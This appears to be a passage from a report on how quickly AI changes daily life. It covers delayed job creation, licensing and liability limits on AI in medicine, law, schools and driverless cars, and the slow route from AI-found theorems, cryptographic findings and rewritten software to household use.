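### Do job losses come before job creation?

In their November 2026 paper, Esposito and Zhang argue that technology changes employment at two "margins", and that job losses appear before job gains. A software company that uses AI to answer support tickets already has a product, customers and a queue of tickets, so it can cut staff hours quickly. A founder who builds a new product with AI may soon have a prototype, but still has to find customers and may hire nobody until then. Payroll statistics therefore show the cuts promptly, but the new jobs only later. Both authors list an affiliation with micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

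The main historical case is computing. From 1982 to 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. By 1998, firms that had started since 1978 employed 42% of workers on payrolls. These numbers show how much employment depends on new firms, but they don't isolate the effect of computers, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and old firms shrink and close in any period.

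Esposito and Zhang come closer to a test by comparing 84 industries, using patents from the 1980s to judge how exposed each was to automation. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, established firms had lost an extra 5 jobs for every 100 the industry had in 1978, and new firms had made up less than one of those 5. These early losses are clear, though 1982 was also the bottom of a deep recession that may have hit the same industries. By 1998, the extra loss at established firms was about 9 and the extra gain at new firms about 6, but the margins of error were roughly 13 and 14, so there may have been no recovery.

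Counts of new job titles disagree about whether computers created new work late. In one count, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of American employment in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, which fits that idea. A count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which uses different lists of titles, gives 8.2% for 1990 and 4.4% for 2000. Data on electricity can't show whether losses came before new work either, because the earliest comparable figure is for 1940, more than forty years after the power line from Niagara. The claim that losses come first is therefore based mostly on a few years of one technology's history.

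Esposito and Zhang also simulate an economy in which computing for AI becomes 50% more efficient and new projects become easier to start. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which they think is closer to the real pace, hours fall by 0.23%, which hardly anyone would notice in a national total, and recover in just under seven years. If people respond to higher incomes by wanting somewhat more leisure, paid hours are still below their old level after 15 years. A 50% gain is also small compared with the recent fall in AI's price, and a larger gain could displace more work.

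We can't yet tell from official data whether the model is right. Across 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026, those more exposed to language models lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Exposure was not linked to openings of new workplaces. Esposito and Zhang admit that their model predicts these results but that the same results would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

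Their warning that payrolls miss some new work is better supported. In 2024 the number of American businesses with no employees grew by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most of those businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't show how many of them AI had any part in creating. But when a laid-off designer starts working for herself, her life has changed and she has some income, while a payroll survey records only the job she lost.

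### What would show that the jobs test has been met

The clearest sign would be employment in occupations exposed to AI falling behind employment in less exposed ones at every age. If the exposed occupations employ four in ten workers, a 25% shortfall across all ages, caused mainly by AI, would affect one worker in ten. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure each month, so a gap among people in their thirties and forties should show up there early. The evidence would be stronger if the gap also appeared in government surveys, and if firms that use AI heavily were reducing their exposed jobs faster than similar firms that don't.

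The pay part of the test needs more care because many people's pay changes by a tenth for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Danish records, the standard deviation of earnings changes among similar workers was about 30 percentage points. Counting changes of a tenth therefore isn't enough to show AI's effect. Researchers would have to find that these changes had become more common in exposed occupations than in comparable ones, and that the increase, added to job losses and changes of occupation, covered one worker in ten. Average pay could stay flat even then, since raises for some workers could cancel cuts for others. Researchers could also cheaply repeat the Danish survey question about whether AI had changed people's pay. In 2024, 2.3% of chatbot users said it had, and that share should rise well before national wage figures move.

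## Estimating the delay from licensing, liability and public institutions

Ordinary people meet experts mostly through services with rules about who can do the work. For example, a clinic can't let AI write prescriptions on its own because the law reserves that job for licensed people, whereas an employer can usually buy an AI system and cut a department without asking permission. How soon AI changes these regulated services depends on who must give permission, who pays and who is liable for mistakes.

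### Advice that needed no permission

Chatbots avoided most of these rules. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as general-purpose software and told users not to treat it as a doctor, so it needed no medical licence. In January 2026, a little over three years after the launch, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health.

Someone who skips an appointment because a chatbot's answer was good enough counts towards the services test, and licensing boards can't prevent that. But they control the next step, such as a prescription, a blood test or a lawyer's appearance in court. A household could therefore start getting much of its advice from AI years before AI can act on any of it.

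### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been unusually willing to relax its rules for AI. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign an agreement relaxing a state rule for one company while it tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office can extend it twice, so a pilot can run for at most three years. After that, the legislature or the agency would have to change the rule itself.

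The best-known pilot, run by the company Doctronic, became public in January 2026. Patients in Utah choose a medicine they already take, answer some questions and pay $4. The AI looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counted 192 drugs the AI could renew, and the state has since removed two from the list.

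The doctors' supervision loosens in stages. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors check them soon afterwards. Eventually, doctors check only a random sample. Under the original agreement, the second stage could start after 250 renewals in total. The state has since changed the requirement to 250 for each group of medicines, which is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how well the AI will handle antidepressants.

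In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. They argued that every refill needs a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs, and that without one a patient can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. A working group from the board now meets the AI office regularly to discuss proposals, which gives the board influence over later pilots.

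Few people have used the service. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state figures, obtained by local journalists, that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is eight or nine requests a day in a state of about 3.5 million people. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the data for the state. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

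Such small numbers can't show that a system is safe. If each renewal has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of no serious harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* renewals without serious harm rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk above about 3/*n*. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which runs another refill pilot, to complete 250 renewals with doctors agreeing more than 98% of the time, then 1,000 more with over 99% agreement. Even if none of those 1,250 renewals caused serious harm, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 400. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 renewals without serious harm, or almost ten years at the rate Doctronic received requests this year.

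A state that keeps a pilot small to protect patients also takes longer to collect the evidence it would need to end the restrictions. Several states could collect that evidence much faster by pooling their results.

In October, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats mild and moderate acne in adults, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives its price as $4.99 a month and up. The app can choose only from a list of creams and gels, and must turn away pregnant patients and severe cases. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued in the next stage of 500, and then check a weekly sample. The state's own description has longer intervals,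 with weekly reviews and then monthly samples. The state is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That's a reasonable way to choose pilots, but it means they begin with the treatments that matter least to most households.

Utah has also tightened its rules on liability. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, and the company must have malpractice insurance or be able to cover claims itself. But Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

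Federal law could still stop these pilots, because Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke has asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. But in August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. The State of Utah's slide deck *Healthcare AI* raises the idea of a "digital residency" for AI, modelled on a doctor's training. Utah had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it prepared the slides.

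Rules like these have changed both very slowly and very quickly in American medicine. The University of Colorado began training the first nurse practitioners, nurses who can diagnose and prescribe, in 1965. Sixty years later, only a little over half of the states let them practise without a doctor's involvement. But when the pandemic arrived in 2020, the federal government lifted most of Medicare's limits on remote appointments within weeks. Medicare patients had about 840,000 such appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. The technology already existed, so the obstacles had mainly been permission and payment.

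### Radiology, ten years after the prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. That year American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the specialty was among the best paid in medicine.

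Part of the explanation is that most early tools looked for only one or two problems each, such as a stroke or a broken bone, whereas a radiologist has to notice any problem on the scan. Reading images also takes up only part of a radiologist's day. And if scans become cheaper or quicker to read, doctors order more of them.

Regulation and insurance payments also affect adoption. The FDA cleared nearly all of these products to help a doctor, who still signs the report and is responsible for it. Insurers pay for the doctor's reading whether or not the doctor used software, so a hospital that buys the software usually has to pay for it from other funds.

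An AI test for diabetic eye disease spread slowly even after regulators allowed it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker accepted liability for wrong results. American doctors got a standard billing code for such tests only in 2021. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 uses of the code in a very large database of insurance claims up to mid-2023. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes checked every year or two, so five years after the authorisation most patients had never had the test. Clinics had to buy a special camera and fit the test into a visit, and the payment was often too small to make that worthwhile.

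Screening for breast cancer looks more promising. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. A woman in the trial would have noticed no difference, since she still went to the clinic and waited for a letter. She might notice a change if the clinic used the saved time to shorten its queue.

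### Legal advice

In the United States, each state decides who may practise law, and most states count advice about a person's particular case as practising law. The state's highest court usually sets the rules, with lawyers' associations closely involved. Clients mostly pay their own legal fees. A lawyer who gives bad advice can lose their licence and face a malpractice claim, while a chatbot company typically relies on terms of service stating that its product isn't a lawyer.

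Software companies have fought over this boundary for years. North Carolina's bar told LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, to stop in 2008, and the two sides did not settle until 2015. In January 2023 a start-up called DoNotPay planned to use AI to feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. It dropped the plan within weeks, after its founder said bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

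Licensing rules can delay even free advice from humans. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers fill in a one-page reply to a debt collector's lawsuit. A federal judge allowed it in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025 and sent the case back to the lower court.

A few places have relaxed their rules on legal services. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began letting approved companies try new kinds of legal service, some using software or people without law degrees, though it narrowed the scheme in 2024. Arizona has allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms since 2021. England and Wales have gone further. Anyone there may give general legal advice, and the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting a court case. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses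 recover debts of up to £10,000. The client approves each step, the AI may not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible.

Legal help could still change sooner than medicine, because people have the right to represent themselves. A tenant can ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice and draft a reply, then file it in her own name. She doesn't need a licensed professional to approve it, as she would for a prescription drug. If many people do this, the courts will be the next bottleneck, because they have to read whatever people file.

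### Schools

School boards can restrict or allow AI faster than medical regulators can. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May. In September 2026, the city announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the two largest US school districts. Their new rules may not last either, and they do little to stop a child from using a chatbot at home.

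Boards have little good evidence. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested AI help for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and left exam scores about the same as no AI. Because practice improved with both versions, a parent watching homework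 would have thought both were working.

Better studies take time. If a trial lasts a school year and analysis and review take another, companies will have long since replaced the model it tested by the time the results come out. A board that insists on evidence about the current product will therefore always have to wait.

Liability for bad teaching is a smaller obstacle than liability in medicine, because American courts have refused since the 1970s to hear claims for "educational malpractice". School boards worry more about privacy, cheating and angry parents. They also have to fit any new tool around exams and timetables. Pocket calculators were cheap by the mid-1970s, but the SAT, the main American college entrance exam, didn't allow them until 1994. Schools also look after children while their parents work, so even an excellent AI tutor wouldn't remove the need for school buildings and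 adults to staff them.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the most fully documented case of AI moving from a demonstration to a public service in which mistakes can kill.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert race run by DARPA, an American military research agency |
| 2007 | Six finish a second DARPA contest, on streets with other traffic |
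| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving project, later called Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin, Texas |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a paid service with no driver to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona |
| 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours |
| Early 2026 | Waymo gives more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas |

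Self-driving cars took 15 years to get from the desert race to a paid ride without a driver. Most of that delay was technical. Arizona's governor had opened the state's roads to self-driving tests in 2015, five years before the Phoenix service, and its regulators required very little. The cars handled ordinary driving well quite early, but engineers needed years more to make them cope with rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

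Proving that the cars were safe was a separate problem, and the arithmetic is the same as for Utah's prescriptions. About 1.09 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. When Waymo opened in Phoenix, it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. It relied on simulations and data from less serious crashes for the rest of its safety case. By early 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company's researchers estimated that they had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare.

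Since 2020 the delays have had more to do with accidents, politics and money. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later, but Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow.

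New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Drivers' groups had campaigned against it.

In early 2026, Waymo provided fewer than one in 10,000 of the trips Americans make. The company was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year, which would still be one or two in 10,000. Most Americans have never been in a driverless car, although San Francisco residents see them every day.

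The self-driving timeline probably overstates the delay for services delivered on a screen. Waymo has to buy cars, build depots and prepare for each city separately, but an AI doctor that Texas approved could serve the whole state the next morning. On-screen services are more likely to face the same years of proving safety and the same risk that one badly handled accident closes a company.

### Public opposition

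People can also slow AI down even when they have no complaint about a particular service. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. But surveys show weekly use rising, so people who dislike AI don't necessarily avoid it.

Data centres have given that dislike a local target. Residents object to the noise, water use and possible effect on their electricity bills. Unlike a language model, a data centre needs planning permission. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects stalled or cancelled amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025.

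A shortage of data centres would probably have only a small direct effect on ordinary people's access to AI. If it doubled the cost of running every model, the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye estimated would cancel the increase in a little over three months. A lasting shortage would do more damage to the newest and most demanding uses, such as agents that work for days, and it could slow the fall in price.

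Lambert fears a broader stall in AI, like the one in nuclear power. American utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. Opposition contributed, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but rising costs and weaker demand for electricity had already led utilities to cancel many orders. A reactor is also easy to block because it sits in one place for decades, while a chatbot that most voters use every week would be much harder to take away. Opponents are more likely to block AI services that still need a new law, since they only have to keep the law as it is.

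### The cost of mistakes and the cost of waiting

The best argument for licensing is that patients and clients can't check the advice. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave each person a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted those same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Some users of the models left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result is a reason not to judge a medical service by its model's exam scores.

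Doctors also catch problems nobody asked them about. Nonalgorithmic notes that some medicines on Doctronic's list can be taken safely only with blood tests, and that the public documents don't show whether the system can see a patient's results.

But many people don't have the doctor or lawyer that the rules assume. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Many of them would have no lawyer if they didn't use an imperfect AI one.

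Suppose 1,000 people need a blood pressure drug renewed. If only doctors may renew it, 100 people can't get an appointment and run out, and the doctors make harmful mistakes with 1% of the other 900, or nine people. If AI may renew it, everyone gets the drug, but the AI makes harmful mistakes with 2%, or 20 people. The AI makes mistakes twice as often, but it is still better for patients overall if leaving 100 people without the drug does more harm than the 11 additional mistakes.

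A regulator who counts only mistakes will prefer doctors to AI, because that count leaves out people who went without care. Those people are harder to count, since they don't appear in a clinic's records. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. It also listed no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most of those measurements for later. Without that data, Utah could finish the pilot knowing how often the AI disagreed with doctors but not whether anyone was healthier.

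### Putting years on the permissions

The ranges below are rough guesses at the time between the first product good enough for the work and the point when most people in a rich country could legally use it at a reasonable price. They don't include the further time people would take to adopt it.

| Service | Delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from a chatbot | None | Nobody has to approve it |
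| Renewed prescriptions and treatment of minor conditions | 3 to 10 years | Pilots last up to three years, then other states or countries must follow |
| Treatment of serious illness without a doctor's approval | 10 to 25 years | Rare harms take very large trials to rule out |
| Routine legal help that goes beyond information | 3 to 10 years | Courts and lawyers' associations decide, often state by state |
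| AI teaching for a large part of the school day | 5 to 15 years | Evidence is slow, and exams and timetables have to change |
| Driverless rides | 10 to 20 years | Each city needs vehicles, preparation and often a political decision |

The low end of each range is based on governments copying each other quickly, as they did with remote appointments in 2020. Slower change, more like what happened with the rules for nurse practitioners, would lead to the high end. A scandal could make any of these delays longer.

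Some of these services could also change without new permission, if licensed people used AI to serve many more clients. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines doctors managing thousands more patients, with AI ordering tests and analysing the results. The doctor's name would still be on every prescription, and the patient might get an answer the same day. How far this can go depends on how many decisions a doctor can responsibly approve in an hour, and on whether insurers will cover a doctor who approves them that fast.

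## How expert work in mathematics and programming reaches a household

AI has reached expert level more clearly in mathematics and programming than in any other field. Nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem, and almost anyone can release an app. Yet households mostly aren't noticing the results, because a proof or a program is usually an early step towards something a person can use, and many of the later steps are as slow as ever.

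### A year of theorems

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result had yet been a major breakthrough. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In July an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the computing needed to find all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000.

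On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found the proof by working with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, certified the next day that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous problems solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 so far in 2026, all with AI.

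No human has read the whole Riemann proof, and Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages. Alberto argues that when nobody understands a proof, nothing happens. That seems right for any new methods in those pages, but an engineer can use a theorem without following its proof. No product had been held up for lack of this proof, because people could already use the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had checked the first 12 trillion cases by computer and had spent a century working out what would follow if it were true.

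Matrix multiplication looks more promising, because language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two grids with *n* rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published a proof that 2.25 is possible. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that proof for human readers. In November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent cannot go below 2.25.

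Even so, Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result would not change practical computing. The exponent describes how the work grows for enormous grids and ignores any fixed multiplier. If, as an invented example, the new method took a million times *n*^2.25 steps for grids with *n* rows, it would beat the schoolbook method only once *n* passed 100 million. The grids in a language model typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

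### What earlier theorems waited for

Some theorems end up in ordinary life. The table lists four, with the year each became part of a product or service.

| Mathematics | Everyday use | Gap | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | Paying by card in a web browser, 1995 | 232 years | Any use for it, then one new idea, then the web |
| Radon's formula, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years | Computers and detectors |
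| Gallager's error-correcting codes, 1960 | 5G phones, 2019 | 59 years | Cheap, fast chips |
| Arıkan's polar codes, 2009 | 5G phones, 2019 | 10 years | A better way to decode them, then a new phone standard |

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and measures how much comes out. If a beam enters with strength *I*₀ and leaves with strength *I*, then ln(*I*₀/*I*) is the body's total absorption along that line. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that the totals along all the lines are enough to work out the absorption at every point, which gives a picture of the inside. He wasn't thinking about X-rays, and nobody at the time could have done the calculations for a useful picture.

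The physicist Allan Cormack, who hadn't seen Radon's paper, solved the problem again and published his answer in 1963 and 1964, to almost no response. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, then built a scanner using a cruder method of his own. His first laboratory scan took nine days of measurement and two and a half hours on a large computer. So almost none of the 54-year wait was for mathematics. Even after the first patient's scan, CT took decades to become routine. Americans had about 3 million scans in 1980 and more than 60 million a year by the mid-2000s.

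Online payment took longer because nobody needed it for two centuries after Euler proved the theorem behind it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used that theorem to make RSA, a kind of lock that anyone can close but only the owner can open. In a toy version, a shop publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. A customer who wants to send the number 4 works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The shop works out 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. A thief who splits 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the secret 7, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to split.

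RSA used a new idea, the public key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had proposed only a year earlier. The remaining 18 years were mostly a wait for home computers, the web and online shops.

Error-correcting codes add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can repair any that noise has changed. Robert Gallager described an excellent family of these codes in his doctoral thesis, but decoding them took more computing than was practical at the time, and engineers largely forgot them until the mid-1990s. Satellite television began using them around 2005, and 5G phones use them for data.

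Polar codes, invented by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan, went into the same phones after only ten years. The phone industry already had the chips, and it brings in a new standard about once a decade, so its engineers were looking for better codes. Some of those ten years were spent waiting for mathematics, because Arıkan's codes worked well only on very long messages until Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy published a better decoding method in 2011.

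If AI had supplied each piece of missing mathematics as soon as somebody wanted it, polar codes might have arrived a year or two earlier, and the CT scanner about when it did. These four examples are famous successes, chosen because they led to practical uses. They give some idea of how long a useful theorem takes to reach people, but not of how likely a new theorem is to be useful. Most of the 2026 results will probably never reach people.

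### Breaking codes is faster

Mathematics can affect people much sooner when it breaks something they already rely on. A thief with a working attack on a bank's encryption needs no factory, licence or customers, so the bank has to respond as soon as it learns that such an attack may exist.

A low-stakes case from July involved HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures. These signatures let a phone check that an update really comes from its maker. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

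Halving a key's strength cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If a forger once needed 2^128 steps, they would now need 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded organisation. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published its findings. No household could have noticed, because no product used HAWK.

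The weaknesses announced in December affect systems in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American government networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other companies urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out".

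They haven't said which methods are affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or its main rival is at risk. But Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the findings don't break the version of RSA common in online finance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

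Organisations can move this fast only because replacement methods already exist. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA. The US standards agency asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Its draft timetable allowed the old methods to stay in use until 2035. AI has shortened the last part of this thirty-year process. If the switch goes well, a family will see only an ordinary software update. They would notice the change if criminals found the weaknesses before their bank had switched, or if they owned a device too old to update.

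### Half a million lines in eleven days

A program can reach a household more directly than a theorem because the program can itself be the product. Programs also take much less work to write than they used to. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, so they averaged nearly 50,000 lines a day.

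GitHub, which stores and manages code for programmers, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

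Both jobs suited AI unusually well. Anyone rewriting a program has a working version to copy, can run the old and new versions side by side, and doesn't have to decide what the program should do. Users of a successful rewrite notice nothing except perhaps fewer crashes, and in these two cases the users were programmers anyway.

### Looking for the cheap software

If programming has become cheap, people might expect more apps. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), the programmer Mike Judge charted new apps, games, websites and public code projects, and found no sign of a surge. But by early 2026, the app-tracking company Appfigures was reporting a sharp rise in new releases in both Apple's and Google's stores.

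People may not install more apps just because app stores offer more. The audience-measurement company comScore reported in 2017 that about half of American smartphone users downloaded no apps in a typical month. Someone who already has apps for maps, banking and messaging may never see the new ones.

Software prices haven't obviously fallen. Microsoft raised the American price of its basic home Office subscription from $7 to $10 a month in January 2025 and added AI features. Much of what people pay for in an app isn't programming. The music service Spotify pays about two thirds of its revenue to the owners of the music and spends about a tenth on research and development. If AI did all of that research and development for free, and Spotify passed on the whole saving, a $12 subscription would fall by a little over a dollar.

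In 2024, American employers had about 1.9 million software developers and testers, who typically earned about $130,000 a year. Their pay came to roughly $250 billion, less than 1% of GDP, so making all of today's software for free would lower prices across the economy by less than 1% on average, and only once. The test for goods and prices requires that something making up 5% of household spending halve in price. For the average American household, 5% is about $320 a month, more than most families spend on software and streaming together.

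Better software is harder to measure, because nobody publishes an index of how often a hospital's booking page fails or how long a tax form takes. Companies may also spend their savings on features that few customers asked for. Fewer crashes and shorter forms would benefit households, but people would probably not say their lives had changed.

The most interesting evidence comes from people who make programs for themselves. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds an app or website from a description in ordinary language, said in November 2025 that it was close to 8 million users, who were starting about 100,000 projects a day. Eight million is about 1% of the 700 million people who were using AI each week a few months later. The total number of people making their own programs is higher, because Lovable has competitors and chatbots can now write small programs too. These figures don't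 show how many of the projects anyone still used a month later.

Home-made programs could matter more than new apps in a store, because they can meet needs too small to interest a company. A parent might make a page that works out whose turn it is to drive to football practice, or a carer might make one that tracks an elderly father's pills. The best sign that this change had become visible would be a survey finding that a large share of people use a program every week that they or someone they know made. That could happen within two or three years, since the tools are already on sale and nobody else has to change how they work.

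### Medicines and materials still need testing

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) recounts that after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in October, some people said AI would soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. Frank, an astrophysicist, calls the results a real achievement but notes that humans gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Medicine also differs from mathematics because a molecule that looks ideal on a screen may turn out to damage the liver, while no experiment can overturn a proof that a computer has checked.

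Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, for example, took two days, but getting it authorised took another eleven months, even in an emergency and with governments paying for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The company and its partners in the US government settled on a design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received an injection in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

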